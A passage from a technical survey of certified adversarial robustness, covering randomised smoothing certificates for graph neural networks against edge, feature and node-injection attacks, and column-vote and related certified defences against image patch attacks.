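The required vote share rises quickly with the number of changed edges. At $\beta=0.7$, the winning class needs more than 79% of the vote to cover one changed edge, 97.1% for five, 99.45% for ten and 99.94% for fifteen. Wang and colleagues prove that their bound, like the Gaussian one, is the best possible without further knowledge of the base classifier.

### How equal flip rates flood a sparse graph

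Real graphs have far more absent edges than present ones. In Cora-ML, only about one pair of nodes in 500 has an edge. Flipping 1% of all entries in the adjacency matrix removes about 80 real edges and adds about 39,000 false ones. As Bojchevski and colleagues point out, that is around 28 false neighbours per node, while the average node has 6 real ones. Most of the edges in the base classifier's input are then false.

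A flip rate of 1% gives very little protection. The winning class needs 99.5% of the vote to cover one changed edge and 99.995% to cover two. Higher rates give better certificates but destroy more of the graph. At a rate of 50%, every noisy graph is equally likely whatever the original was, so no attack on the edges can have any effect. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, certified accuracy at $\beta=0.5$ did not depend on the budget, because the smoothed model was using only the node features.

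Bojchevski and colleagues use noise that deletes each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with a separate probability $p_+$. In one experiment on Cora-ML, they set $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$, which on average removes about 3,200 edges and adds about 80.

The bound is also quick to compute. At entries where the clean and attacked graphs agree, the noise is the same for both and cancels out of the ratio. Only the $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges matter. If a noisy graph differs from the clean one in $q$ of those entries, its ratio is

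$$\Lambda_q=s^{\,q-r_d}\;u^{\,q-r_a},\qquad\text{where } s=\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\ \text{ and }\ u=\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}$$

There are thus only $r_a+r_d+1$ regions, whatever the size of the graph. In an earlier method for discrete data, the number of regions could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes. On ImageNet images with 256 brightness levels, Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certificates as that method but computed the bound in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days, excluding the time needed to estimate the vote.

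They measured the benefit of using separate addition and deletion rates on node features, which are also mostly zeros. For a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML, setting both rates to 10% gave an average certified radius of 2.03 features for both additions and deletions. With $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, the averages rose to 3.38 additions and 9.99 deletions. They report an even wider gap for edges but give no figures.

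### Deletion-only noise, worked through

In the simplest case, the noise only deletes edges, each with probability $p_-=0.8$. Let $p$ be the winning class's share of the vote on the clean graph. The class still wins on the attacked graph if its share there stays above one half.

Suppose the attacker adds $r$ edges. With probability $0.8^r$, the noise deletes all of them, and the rest of the copy has exactly the same distribution as a noisy copy of the clean graph. The winning class keeps its share $p$ in those cases. In all other cases at least one false edge survives. The clean vote never included such a graph, so the certificate has to assume that the base classifier gets it wrong. The winning class therefore keeps at least

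$$0.8^{\,r}\,p$$

Now suppose the attacker removes $r$ edges. Noisy copies of the attacked graph are graphs that the clean vote already included, because the noise deletes those same $r$ edges with probability $0.8^r$. In the worst case, all the losing votes, with a total share of $1-p$, fall on these copies. Their share of the attacked vote is then $(1-p)/0.8^r$, and the winning class keeps at least

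$$1-\frac{1-p}{0.8^{\,r}}$$

The table gives the share $p$ that the clean vote must exceed for each budget.

| Edges changed | If the attacker adds them | If the attacker removes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.781 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.744 |
| 4 | impossible | 0.795 |
| 10 | impossible | 0.946 |
| 20 | impossible | 0.994 |

Four additions cannot be certified even with a unanimous vote, because $0.8^4$ is only 0.41. Deletions have no such limit, and ten are certified once $p$ exceeds about 0.95.

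In principle, randomly adding edges would lift the limit on additions, since the vote on the clean graph would include some graphs with false edges. In a sparse graph, however, the addition rate has to be so low that this hardly helps. With the rates from the Cora-ML experiment, $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$, certifying a single added edge requires more than 99.998% of the vote.

The asymmetry is unfortunate because attackers can usually add edges more easily than remove them. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a deletion certificate still helps if an attacker may have already added edges to the received graph, because removing those edges would give the clean graph.

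### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute the exact vote for a realistic network, so the certificate relies on a sample. Under deletion-only noise, for example, Cora-ML has $2^{7981}$ possible noisy copies. The procedure first draws a small number of copies, 100 in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, to guess the winning class. It then draws a much larger, fresh set to estimate that class's share. Using one set for both steps would bias the estimate upwards, since the class that leads in a sample often leads partly by chance.

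A certificate needs a lower bound on the true share, because an overestimate could certify a vulnerable input. The Clopper–Pearson method gives such a bound. If the class wins $k$ of $n$ votes, the bound $\underline p$ is the share at which $k$ or more votes would occur with a probability of only $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,\underline p^{\,i}(1-\underline p)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ and 9,700 of 10,000 votes, the bound is about 0.964. Under the deletion-only noise above, this certifies 11 deletions, whereas the raw vote share of 0.97 would give 12.

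If all $n$ votes agree, the equation reduces to $\underline p=\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha=0.001$ and 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.9993, and it cannot be higher even if the base classifier gives the same answer on every possible copy. The number of samples therefore limits the certified radius, as the next table shows for the same $\alpha$.

| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest Gaussian radius | Deletions certified at $p_-=0.8$ |
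|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 19 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 29 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 50 |

Taking ten times as many samples raises the number of certified deletions by about ten, but certified additions stay at three because that limit comes from the noise.

With more than two classes, a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share can give a larger radius than assuming all the remaining votes go to one rival. All the bounds must then hold at once, so Bojchevski and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of classes for each one. This slightly reduces the lower bound on the winner's share, but the result was still better in most of their experiments.

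The value of $\alpha$ is also the largest probability that a certificate is wrong because of an unlucky sample. Cohen and colleagues used 0.001, so certifying 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. Bojchevski and colleagues used 0.01 with a million samples. In the ImageNet experiments, lowering $\alpha$ had little effect on certified accuracy.

Sampling also affects the predictions. The certificate applies to the exact vote, but a deployed system has to estimate the winner from a sample and should abstain when the result is too close. On ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.25$ and a 0.1% limit on the chance of returning the wrong class, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 samples per image and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote close to a tie, which does not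 change the winner of the exact vote but can make the system abstain much more often.

### What the first graph certificates covered

Wang and colleagues report that a graph convolutional network on Cora, smoothed with equal flip rates and $\beta=0.7$, had a certified accuracy of 55% against five added or deleted edges, 50% against ten and 49% against fifteen. They allow the attacker to change only edges at the target node, a narrower threat than changes anywhere in the graph. The figures come from only 100 test nodes, so each has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

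These results required 50,000 samples per node instead of the usual 10,000. At this noise level and a confidence level of 99.9%, certifying a node against changes to fifteen edges takes about 14,000 samples that all give the same label, so 10,000 would not have been enough for any node. The noise adds about 800 false edges to a node with around four real ones. Roughly half the test nodes still kept the correct label in more than 99.9% of noisy copies, so these predictions probably depend little on the nodes' own edges.

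On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules in two classes, their certified accuracy was 45% against changes to five or ten edges and 40% against changes to fifteen. A model that always predicted the more common class would do better, because it would be right for at least half the molecules and no attack could change its answer.

Bojchevski and colleagues report mainly the share of nodes certified, whether or not the prediction is correct. Edges were harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest. In a comparison on 50 test nodes, with an overall budget for the attacker, smoothing with deletion-only noise certified significantly more nodes than the 2019 certificate for PageRank-based models. The results are not fully comparable, because the older method certifies the original model and smoothing certifies the vote. For added edges, the older method had not finished after 12 hours.

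Since smoothing works with any model, researchers could also use it to compare architectures. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) used the noise of Bojchevski and colleagues to test several defences on Cora-ML. The table gives the average number of edges certified per correctly classified node and the accuracy of the base classifier without noise.

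| Model | Added edges | Deleted edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | 0.25 | 5.37 | 82.3% |
| GCN that drops edges between dissimilar nodes | 0.02 | 5.43 | 77.5% |
| GCN on a simplified (low-rank) graph | 0.11 | 3.14 | 77.2% |
| APPNP, which spreads predictions by PageRank | 0.47 | 5.53 | 84.1% |
| Soft Medoid with graph diffusion | 0.89 | 6.31 | 77.0% |

The Soft Medoid, their own method, replaces the usual sum over neighbours with an average that gives little weight to vectors far from the others, so a few false neighbours can do less damage. Graph diffusion first links each node to more of its surroundings, so the average includes more neighbours. Together, the two methods more than tripled the certified radius for edge additions but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Even then, correctly classified nodes were certified against less than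 one added edge on average. On Citeseer, the plain network's average certified radius was 0.16 for additions and 5.48 for deletions.

The two defences in the middle of the table were designed to resist attacks on edges, but had smaller addition radii than the undefended network. Their smaller certified radii may only mean that their predictions vary more under random noise, not that they are easier to attack.

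Later tests with more nodes show the same contrast between deletions and additions. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the method of Bojchevski and colleagues as a baseline, with a graph convolutional network and 10,000 samples. Under deletion-only noise at 0.8, certified accuracy against 20 deletions was 48.8% on Cora-ML, 51.7% on Citeseer and 58.7% on PubMed, a larger citation network. Clean accuracy was 78.1%, 70.0% and 78.8% respectively.

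Twenty deletions can remove every edge of a typical node in these graphs, so the model must be able to classify the certified nodes from their features. The vote shares support this. On Cora-ML, the noise deletes all the edges of a node with six neighbours in 26% of copies. The node is certified at 20 deletions only if fewer than 0.6% of all votes go to other classes, so the base classifier can be wrong in at most about 2% of the copies in which the node has no edges left.

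To certify additions, the same study used addition noise of 0.2 and deletion noise of 0.6. On Cora-ML, this adds nearly 800,000 false edges to each noisy copy. The share of edges that join papers of the same class fell from 85% to 17%. Clean accuracy dropped to 14.0%, about the same as guessing among seven classes, and certified accuracy was also 14.0% at every budget up to 20 additions. Certified accuracy probably stayed constant because the smoothed model assigned nearly every node the same label. Removing implausible edges from each noisy copy before classification restored most of the accuracy, but it has a drawback that a later section discusses.

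Part of the weakness comes from treating the model as a black box. The worst-case classifier in the Neyman–Pearson argument can depend on any edge in the graph, whereas a two-layer graph network uses only information from within two steps of the target node. Bojchevski and colleagues also note that neighbouring nodes often have correlated predictions, which their certificate doesn't use because it treats each node separately. Message-aware and collective certificates began to use this structure in 2021.

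## Graph certificates that use the structure of the graph, 2021 to 2024

Black-box smoothing, applied to one node at a time, does not account for two facts: a message-passing network predicts each node's label using only nearby nodes, and the attacker has one budget for all nodes. From 2021 onwards, researchers developed certificates that use these facts. The gains were large, but each requires an extra assumption about the model or the attacker.

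### How many predictions one altered graph can flip

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) starts from an ordinary certificate for each node and works out how many predictions a single altered graph can flip.

In this example, five papers form a chain, each linked to the next. The network has one layer, so a paper's prediction depends on its own features and those of its direct neighbours. The attacker may change two features anywhere in the graph. Two changes among the papers that influence a prediction are enough to flip it, but one is not.

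Each prediction can be flipped on its own, because the attacker can make both changes at that paper. Certifying the papers one by one therefore gives zero out of five. A real attacker has to choose where to make the two changes:

| Where the attacker makes the two changes | Predictions that flip |
|---|---|
| Both at paper 1 | 1, 2 |
| Both at paper 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Both at paper 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| One at paper 2, one at paper 3 | 2, 3 |
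| One at paper 2, one at paper 4 | 3 |

The remaining choices do no better, so at least two of the five papers always keep their labels. The certificate guarantees only this number, because which papers keep their labels depends on the attack.

For a real graph, a solver finds the best attack. Let $b_m$ be the number of features the attacker changes at node $m$, and $R_n$ the set of nodes that can influence the prediction for node $n$. Let $c_n$ be the smallest number of changes that node $n$'s own certificate does not cover, and let $t_n$ be 1 if the prediction may flip and 0 otherwise. With a total budget of $r$, the problem is

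$$\max_{b,\,t}\ \sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in R_n} b_m\ \ge\ c_n t_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r$$

All the other predictions are safe. Schuchardt and colleagues prove that if the individual certificates come from the smoothing method of Bojchevski and colleagues, no better guarantee can be derived from the vote shares and the sets $R_n$ alone.

Solving this in whole numbers takes too long on large graphs, so the method allows fractions. The attacker can then partially flip a prediction, which keeps the certificate sound but weakens it. Suppose the attacker in the example may change only one feature. No prediction can actually flip, but the relaxed problem counts half a flip at each of three papers, or 1.5 in total. This bound still allows one whole flip, so the certificate guarantees only four of the five labels, while the individual certificates would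 have guaranteed all five.

On Citeseer, the average certified budget for feature deletions rose from 7 to 352 with a two-layer graph convolutional network. This average weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at it. A budget of 352 is about one deletion for every six of the graph's 2,110 papers, and an attacker who concentrates the deletions on one paper may still change its predicted class. Solving the problem took 0.3 seconds on Citeseer and 5.6 minutes on PubMed. When the starting point was the 2019 certificate of Zügner and Günnemann and the attacker could add at most 21 features per paper, the average on Citeseer rose from 17 to 971.

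The method can also account for limits on the attacker that the individual certificates cannot represent. On Cora-ML, with a total budget of 1,000 deleted edges, limiting the attacker to at most one deletion per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes.

The advantage disappears if the attacker can add edges. The sets $R_n$ must include every node that could influence a prediction after the attack, and one or two new edges can bring any node within two steps of any other. Each $R_n$ is then the whole graph, and the method does no better than certifying nodes one by one. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore exclude edge additions. The advantage should also be smaller for deeper networks, since every extra layer enlarges the sets.

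### Less noise where it matters most

In some models, such as the PageRank-based APPNP, a node's prediction can depend on nodes at any distance, although nearby nodes still count most. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, adapt the noise to this pattern. They divide the graph into clusters and, when classifying the nodes in one cluster, add little noise there and more in clusters with weaker ties to it. The base classifier therefore receives the most useful information nearly intact, and the heavy noise elsewhere protects against changes further away.

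Each node's certificate then weights a change by where it happens. The prediction for node $n$ is safe as long as

$$\sum_d w_d^{(n)}\,|\tilde x_d-x_d|<\eta^{(n)}$$

where $d$ runs over all the features in the graph. The weight $w_d^{(n)}$ is small where the noise is heavy, and $\eta^{(n)}$ measures how robust the prediction is overall. A collective problem like the one above combines these certificates, with weighted sums in place of plain counts. An attacker who spends the budget in one cluster has little effect on predictions in the others. Setting the weights to zero outside a fixed neighbourhood gives the 2021 certificate as a special case.

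Earlier certificates for binary data are too slow for this purpose, because their running time grows exponentially with the number of different noise levels. The new certificate uses the mean and variance of the class score over the noisy copies, and it covers larger changes when the mean is high and the variance is low. Computing it takes linear time.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method with APPNP on Citeseer, using five clusters. Each cluster needs its own noisy copies, so the 500,000 samples were divided among the clusters, leaving 100,000 for each prediction, while ordinary smoothing used all 500,000 for every prediction. The method still gave better combinations of accuracy and certified radius, especially for deleted features, with accuracy sometimes more than seven percentage points higher. These certificates cover changed features, and the experiments did not test changed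 edges.

The gain depends on choosing the important regions correctly. On graphs, assuming that linked nodes tend to share a class worked well enough for this. In a test on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the method needed 15 noise patterns, and ordinary smoothing with the same total number of samples did better in most settings.

### Cutting off an attacker's messages

In the certificates so far, the size of an attack is measured by the number of individual features changed. But an attacker who controls a social-media account or a document can rewrite everything in it, and each paper in Cora-ML has 2,879 features. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2022) certifies robustness against an attacker who replaces all the features of up to $\rho$ nodes at test time.

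Their noise deletes each edge with probability $p_d$. It also hides each node's features with probability $p_a$, by replacing them with a learned placeholder. If the noise blocks every message from the attacked nodes to the target, the base classifier gives the same answer as on the clean graph. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message gets through. No class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ of the vote, so the winning class $A$ stays ahead of the runner-up $B$ if

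$$p_A-\Delta>p_B+\Delta$$

For a single attacked node $w$ other than the target, the probability is at most

$$\Delta_w\le\Big[1-\prod_{q}\big(1-(1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big](1-p_a)$$

The product runs over all paths $q$ from $w$ to the target with at most as many edges as the network has layers, and $|q|$ is the number of edges in $q$. A message reaches the target only if every edge on its path survives, so longer paths fail more often.

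One experiment on Cora-ML used $p_d=0.31$ and $p_a=0.794$. At these rates, a message reaches the target with probability 0.142 from a neighbour joined to it by one edge, and 0.098 from a node two steps away with a single path. The bound for several attacked nodes is $\Delta=1-\prod_i(1-\Delta_i)$, where $\Delta_i$ is the bound for node $i$ alone. Even a unanimous vote can be certified only if $\Delta$ is below one half, which allows at most four attacked neighbours of this kind or six such nodes two steps away.

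This ceiling is set by the noise and the graph and does not depend on the votes. It is a drawback, but it saves computation, because a very precise estimate of the vote cannot raise the radius further. In one setting on Cora-ML, 2,000 samples were enough, and certification took 17 seconds. The method of Bojchevski and colleagues used a million samples and took up to 25 minutes.

Pruning edges leaves fewer paths to block between the attacker and the target. When Scholten and colleagues pruned the Cora-ML graph from 15,962 directed edges to 14,606, the share of nodes certified against attacks from two steps away rose significantly, while clean accuracy stayed at 80%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker acts after the pruning and cannot influence it. These models also received the target's own features through a separate connection that the noise does not affect. The connection improves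 accuracy but gives no protection if the attacker controls the target.

Scholten and colleagues evaluated on papers that were not in the training graph. Most work on certified graph models, as Lai and colleagues note in *AuditVotes*, instead includes the test papers in the training graph, without their labels. A model can then memorise its own predictions for those papers and ignore all messages at test time, which makes it look perfectly robust.

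Message interception requires a known graph. Each added edge can open new paths to the target, so the certificate does not cover attackers who can add edges freely.

### Adding noise to only some of the nodes

It is wasteful to hide a node completely if the attacker can change only some of its features, or to add noise to every node if the attacker controls only one. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. It selects each node with probability $p$, adds noise only to the selected nodes, and records in an extra column which nodes were selected.

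Suppose the attacker controls $r$ nodes. The noise misses at least one of them with probability

$$\Delta=1-p^{\,r}$$

Such a copy shows the missed node's features exactly, so no copy of this kind can come from both the clean and the attacked graph. The certificate has to assume that all of them vote for the winning class on the clean graph and against it on the attacked one. In the remaining copies, every attacked node has noise, and an existing certificate can take over. Its input is the winning class's share among those copies:

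$$p'=\frac{p_A-\Delta}{1-\Delta}$$

The existing certificate turns $p'$ into a lower bound $\ell$ on the share after the attack, considering only the attacked nodes. The prediction is safe if $(1-\Delta)\,\ell>\tfrac12$.

For example, with $p=0.81$, one attacked node and 95% of the vote, $\Delta$ is 0.19 and $p'$ is 0.938. The existing certificate then has to guarantee a share of more than 0.617 instead of 0.5. Leaving 19% of the nodes untouched in each copy raises this threshold, but it also gives the base classifier cleaner graphs, on which it makes fewer mistakes.

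In the main graph experiment, the attacker could delete up to 40 features of one Cora-ML paper. Ordinary smoothing had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy than hiding whole nodes. Scholten and colleagues found settings of the combined method that improved on both methods, most clearly when the attacker controls few nodes but can change each of them a lot. The certificate needs limits on both the number of attacked nodes and the changes. The method could in principle use noise on edges, but the graph experiments certify only against changes to features.

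### Attackers who add nodes

An attacker who creates fake accounts adds both nodes and edges, an attack that the methods above mostly exclude. Smoothing with deletion-only noise can cover it in principle, because the new nodes cannot affect predictions for other nodes if the noise deletes all their edges. However, if the attacker adds ten nodes with five edges each, noise that deletes each edge with probability 0.8 removes all 50 edges in only about one in 70,000 noisy copies of the graph.

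Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, also delete whole nodes. Let $p_n$ and $p_e$ be the probabilities of deleting a node and an edge. A new node is cut off if the noise deletes it, or if it loses each of its edges separately, because the noise deletes either the edge or the node at the other end. For $\rho$ new nodes with at most $\tau$ edges each, the probability that all of them are cut off is

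$$\tilde p=\Big(p_n+(1-p_n)\,(p_e+p_n-p_e p_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}$$

and the prediction is safe if

$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1$$

With $p_n=0.9$ and $p_e=0.8$, the ten nodes are cut off in 91% of copies, so the winning class needs a lead of only about ten percentage points.

The same argument applies to poisoning. A new model is trained on each noisy copy of the graph, and these models vote. Lai and colleagues trained 1,000 models this way, whereas they used 100,000 noisy copies for a model that was already trained. A variant leaves isolated nodes out of training and voting, which makes the votes more consistent. This variant assumes that the attacker adds no more edges to any node than that node already had.

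The table gives accuracy for attacks with up to five edges per new node. Each figure is the best over several noise settings.

| Attack | Noise | Graph | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 10 new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Edges only | Cora-ML | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| Evasion | Edges and nodes | Cora-ML | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Evasion | Edges only | Citeseer | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Evasion | Edges and nodes | Citeseer | 67.4% | 66.6% |
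| Poisoning | Edges and nodes | Cora-ML | 77.0% | 35.1% |
| Poisoning | Edges and nodes, isolated nodes left out | Cora-ML | 81.9% | 55.4% |
| Poisoning | Edges and nodes | Citeseer | 73.4% | 32.1% |
| Poisoning | Edges and nodes, isolated nodes left out | Citeseer | 71.7% | 42.8% |

The evasion results come with lower clean accuracy and depend on extreme noise. At the rates in the example above, a paper with six neighbours has no edges left in about 99% of copies, so the model classifies it almost entirely from its own features. A simple network that ignores the edges is immune to new nodes at test time and needs no certificate. Lai and colleagues therefore kept only settings in which the smoothed model had higher clean accuracy than such a network. Only the certified accuracy above that baseline is useful.

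They also ran a published injection attack. With 50 new nodes on Cora-ML, one smoothed model kept 76.2% accuracy, although its certificate covered only 2.1% of the test nodes. An undefended graph convolutional network kept 76.4%, so the attack was probably too weak to show how much of the gap between 76.2% and 2.1% comes from a loose certificate.

### Many new nodes and one budget

The value of $\tilde p$ is the same for every node, so certifying nodes one at a time fails for all of them at the same number of new nodes. With $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$ and six edges per new node, $\tilde p$ falls below one half after 30 new nodes, and beyond that this method can't certify any prediction. But 31 new nodes have at most 186 edges in total, too few to attack every node in a large graph.

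In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai and colleagues use this limit. They combine the collective approach with message interception, and let the attacker choose where the new edges go. A message crosses one step with probability $s=(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. In a two-layer network, a target with $k_1$ direct edges from new nodes and $k_2$ two-step paths from them receives at least one message with a probability of at most

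$$1-(1-s)^{k_1}(1-s^2)^{k_2}$$

A target counts as lost when this bound reaches half the winning class's lead. The certificate finds the placement of edges for which the most targets count as lost.

Edges among the new nodes make the exact problem quadratic and NP-hard, so Lai and colleagues relax it to a linear program. Their version tracks only the number of edges each new node has to other new nodes, whereas a standard relaxation tracks every possible edge between them. On Citeseer with 140 new nodes, their version raised the certified share from 73.0% to 81.2% and took about a minute to solve.

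The table gives the share of 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified targets that remain certified, with $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$. Each new node has at most six edges on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer, the average node degree in each graph, rounded up.

| New nodes | Cora-ML, one by one | Cora-ML, collective | Citeseer, one by one | Citeseer, collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
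| 50 | 0% | 89.4% | 0% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 80.0% | 0% | 86.2% |
| 140 | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 81.2% |

A rough calculation explains the Cora-ML figure for 140 new nodes. At these noise rates, $s$ is 0.02, so an attacker using only direct edges needs 35 to defeat a unanimous vote. The attacker has 840 edges, enough for 24 targets, which would leave 76% certified. The rest of the drop comes from two-step paths and votes that are not unanimous.

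With 20 new nodes, the collective certificate is weaker than the individual ones because of the relaxation, as in the five-paper example. Lai and colleagues could solve the exact problem for up to 12 new nodes, and its certified share stayed roughly constant while the relaxed version's fell by about 5%. The collective and individual certificates apply to the same smoothed model, so a defender can compute both and use the stronger result.

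These figures depend on the limit on edges per new node. Lai and colleagues justify the limit by the attacker's need to avoid detection, but many genuine nodes have more edges than average, so a fake node could exceed the limit without standing out. With 25 edges each instead of six, 140 new nodes would have 3,500 edges, enough for 35 direct edges to each of the 100 targets.

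## Patch certificates by majority vote and the move to vision transformers, 2020 to 2022

A patch can contain anything, but all its pixels lie in one small area, so a classifier that sees only a narrow strip of the image usually won't see the patch. In 2020, Levine and Feizi used this fact to certify predictions. Their method classifies the image from every possible strip, takes a vote, and counts how many votes a patch could change. Unlike interval bounds, it worked on ImageNet, though it certified few images there. Vision transformers later raised the accuracy and cut the computation.

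### One column at a time

An ablation is a copy of an image in which all but a small part is hidden. In an earlier defence, Levine and Feizi kept a few randomly scattered pixels in each copy, which protects against an attacker who may change pixels anywhere. Keeping adjacent pixels works better against a patch. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block overlaps it only 25% of the time. The block is also easier to recognise, because neighbouring pixels form edges and textures.

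The version that worked best keeps a column, a strip $b$ pixels wide and as tall as the image. Columns wrap around the edge, so an image $w$ pixels wide has $w$ of them. Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on these columns and give the hidden pixels a value that no real pixel can have. At test time, the base classifier votes on each of the $w$ columns, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

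Like randomised smoothing, derandomised smoothing takes a vote over altered copies of the input, but the set of copies is small enough to list in full. Sampling error therefore cannot make the certificate wrong. A CIFAR-10 image needs 32 evaluations of the base classifier, while the version with scattered pixels needs 10,000 to 100,000.

### How large a lead is safe

Take a patch of $m$ by $m$ pixels whose left edge is at position $i$. A column that starts at position $j$ touches it only if $j$ lies between $i-b+1$ and $i+m-1$. The patch therefore touches

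$$\Delta=m+b-1$$

columns. The base classifier's answer on every other column is the same as before the attack.

Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for class $c$ on the clean image $x$. In the worst case, all $\Delta$ touched columns voted for the winner, and the attacker makes them all vote for the runner-up. The winner loses $\Delta$ votes and the runner-up gains $\Delta$, so the lead shrinks by $2\Delta$. The prediction is safe against every patch of this size if

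$$n_c(x)>\max_{c'\ne c}n_{c'}(x)+2\Delta$$

For an ImageNet image with 224 columns, a column width of 19 and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, $\Delta$ is 50, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. A patch that covers 2% of the pixels can affect 22% of the votes.

The winning class does not always need a majority. With 110 votes out of 224, its prediction is certified as long as no other class has more than nine. Many sampling-based certificates assume that all other votes go to a single class, which would raise the requirement to more than 162 votes. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.4% of validation images by counting every column and 50.4% by sampling columns at random.

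The $2\Delta$ rule assumes that the touched columns all voted for the winner, which may not be true at any patch position. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, check each position separately. They discard the votes that the patch can reach and require the winner to lead by more than $\Delta$ among the rest. Suppose the winner leads by 90 votes in the ImageNet example, which is too few for the simple rule. If the 50 columns at some position favoured the winner by 35 votes to 5, the other 174 columns still favour it by 60, which the attacker's 50 votes cannot reverse. If every position passes this test, the image is certified. In their experiments, the change typically raised certified accuracy by about three percentage points. It leaves clean accuracy unchanged because the predictions are the same.

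### What the column vote certified

On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used columns four pixels wide, so against a 5 × 5 patch the winning class must lead by more than 16 of the 32 votes. Certified accuracy was 57.6% and clean accuracy was 83.8%. Training took about 2.5 GPU hours, compared with 15.4 for the best interval-bound model. Interval bounds remained better on MNIST, with a certified accuracy of 60.4% against 52.4%.

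The base classifier votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can abstain or vote for several classes at once. On MNIST validation images, this rule raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, since many columns of a digit image are blank and would otherwise produce arbitrary votes. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where few columns are blank.

ImageNet was much harder. Later comparisons report that derandomised smoothing had 14.0% certified and 44.4% clean accuracy against patches covering 2% of the pixels. (Levine and Feizi's own test on 1,000 images gave 13.9% and 44.6%.) An ordinary ResNet-50, the same type of network, classifies about 76% of ImageNet images correctly. Most photographs are hard to recognise from a strip showing less than a tenth of the picture, so few images had a large enough lead in votes to be certified.

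The number of columns a patch touches depends only on its width, so a certificate for a 32 × 32 patch also covers a strip 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image. Wide patches are harder to certify against, even when they are small. On CIFAR-10, a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has one pixel fewer than a 5 × 5 square, but it touches 27 of the 32 columns. A certificate would then require a lead of more than 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 votes. Metzen and Yatsura do not regard column smoothing as a general patch defence, because an attacker has no reason to prefer squares.

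Square blocks avoid this problem, but a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 block positions, far more than it has columns. On CIFAR-10, blocks certified slightly fewer images than columns did. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues later found that certified accuracy was up to five percentage points lower with blocks than with columns, even after a search over block sizes.

### Networks that look at small regions in one pass

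Three related defences get all their local votes from a single pass over the unaltered image. They use convolutional networks in which each output depends on only a small square of pixels, such as 17 by 17, so a patch can affect only a few outputs. In a standard ResNet-50, each output can depend on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image. Even with small regions, a patch can still produce a few enormous scores that dominate the average. Clipped BagNet (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore limits the size of each score. Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert reduces each score to 0 or 1 and trains the network directly on the certification margin. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) instead removes the most suspicious scores. For each class, it deletes the window of outputs with the most evidence for that class, then adds up the rest.

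PatchGuard's proof depends on the size of that window, which matches the largest area of outputs that a patch can affect. For any wrong class, the deleted window contains at least as much evidence as the attacker's own window, so the class ends up with no more evidence than it had outside the patch. The attacker can also erase the true class's evidence under the patch, and the defence then deletes that class's strongest remaining window. The image is certified if the true class still has more evidence than every other class for every possible patch position.

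The table compares these methods on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the pixels. The BagCert row is as Salman and colleagues list it.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Derandomised smoothing with columns | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.9% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |

A PatchGuard model whose window fits a 2% patch certifies nothing against a larger patch, so the defender has to guess the size correctly or use a larger window, which lowers accuracy. A single BagCert model works for many patch sizes and shapes. On CIFAR-10, it certified 60% of images against a 5 × 5 patch, with 86% clean accuracy, and at least 40% against rectangles of 24 pixels with any proportions. It certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds, while block smoothing took 788 seconds.

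### Why vision transformers suit the column vote

Salman and colleagues kept the column vote and the $2\Delta$ rule but replaced the convolutional base classifier with a vision transformer. They expected this to help because self-attention relates all visible parts of the strip at once, while a convolutional network combines the strip with its blank surroundings over many layers.

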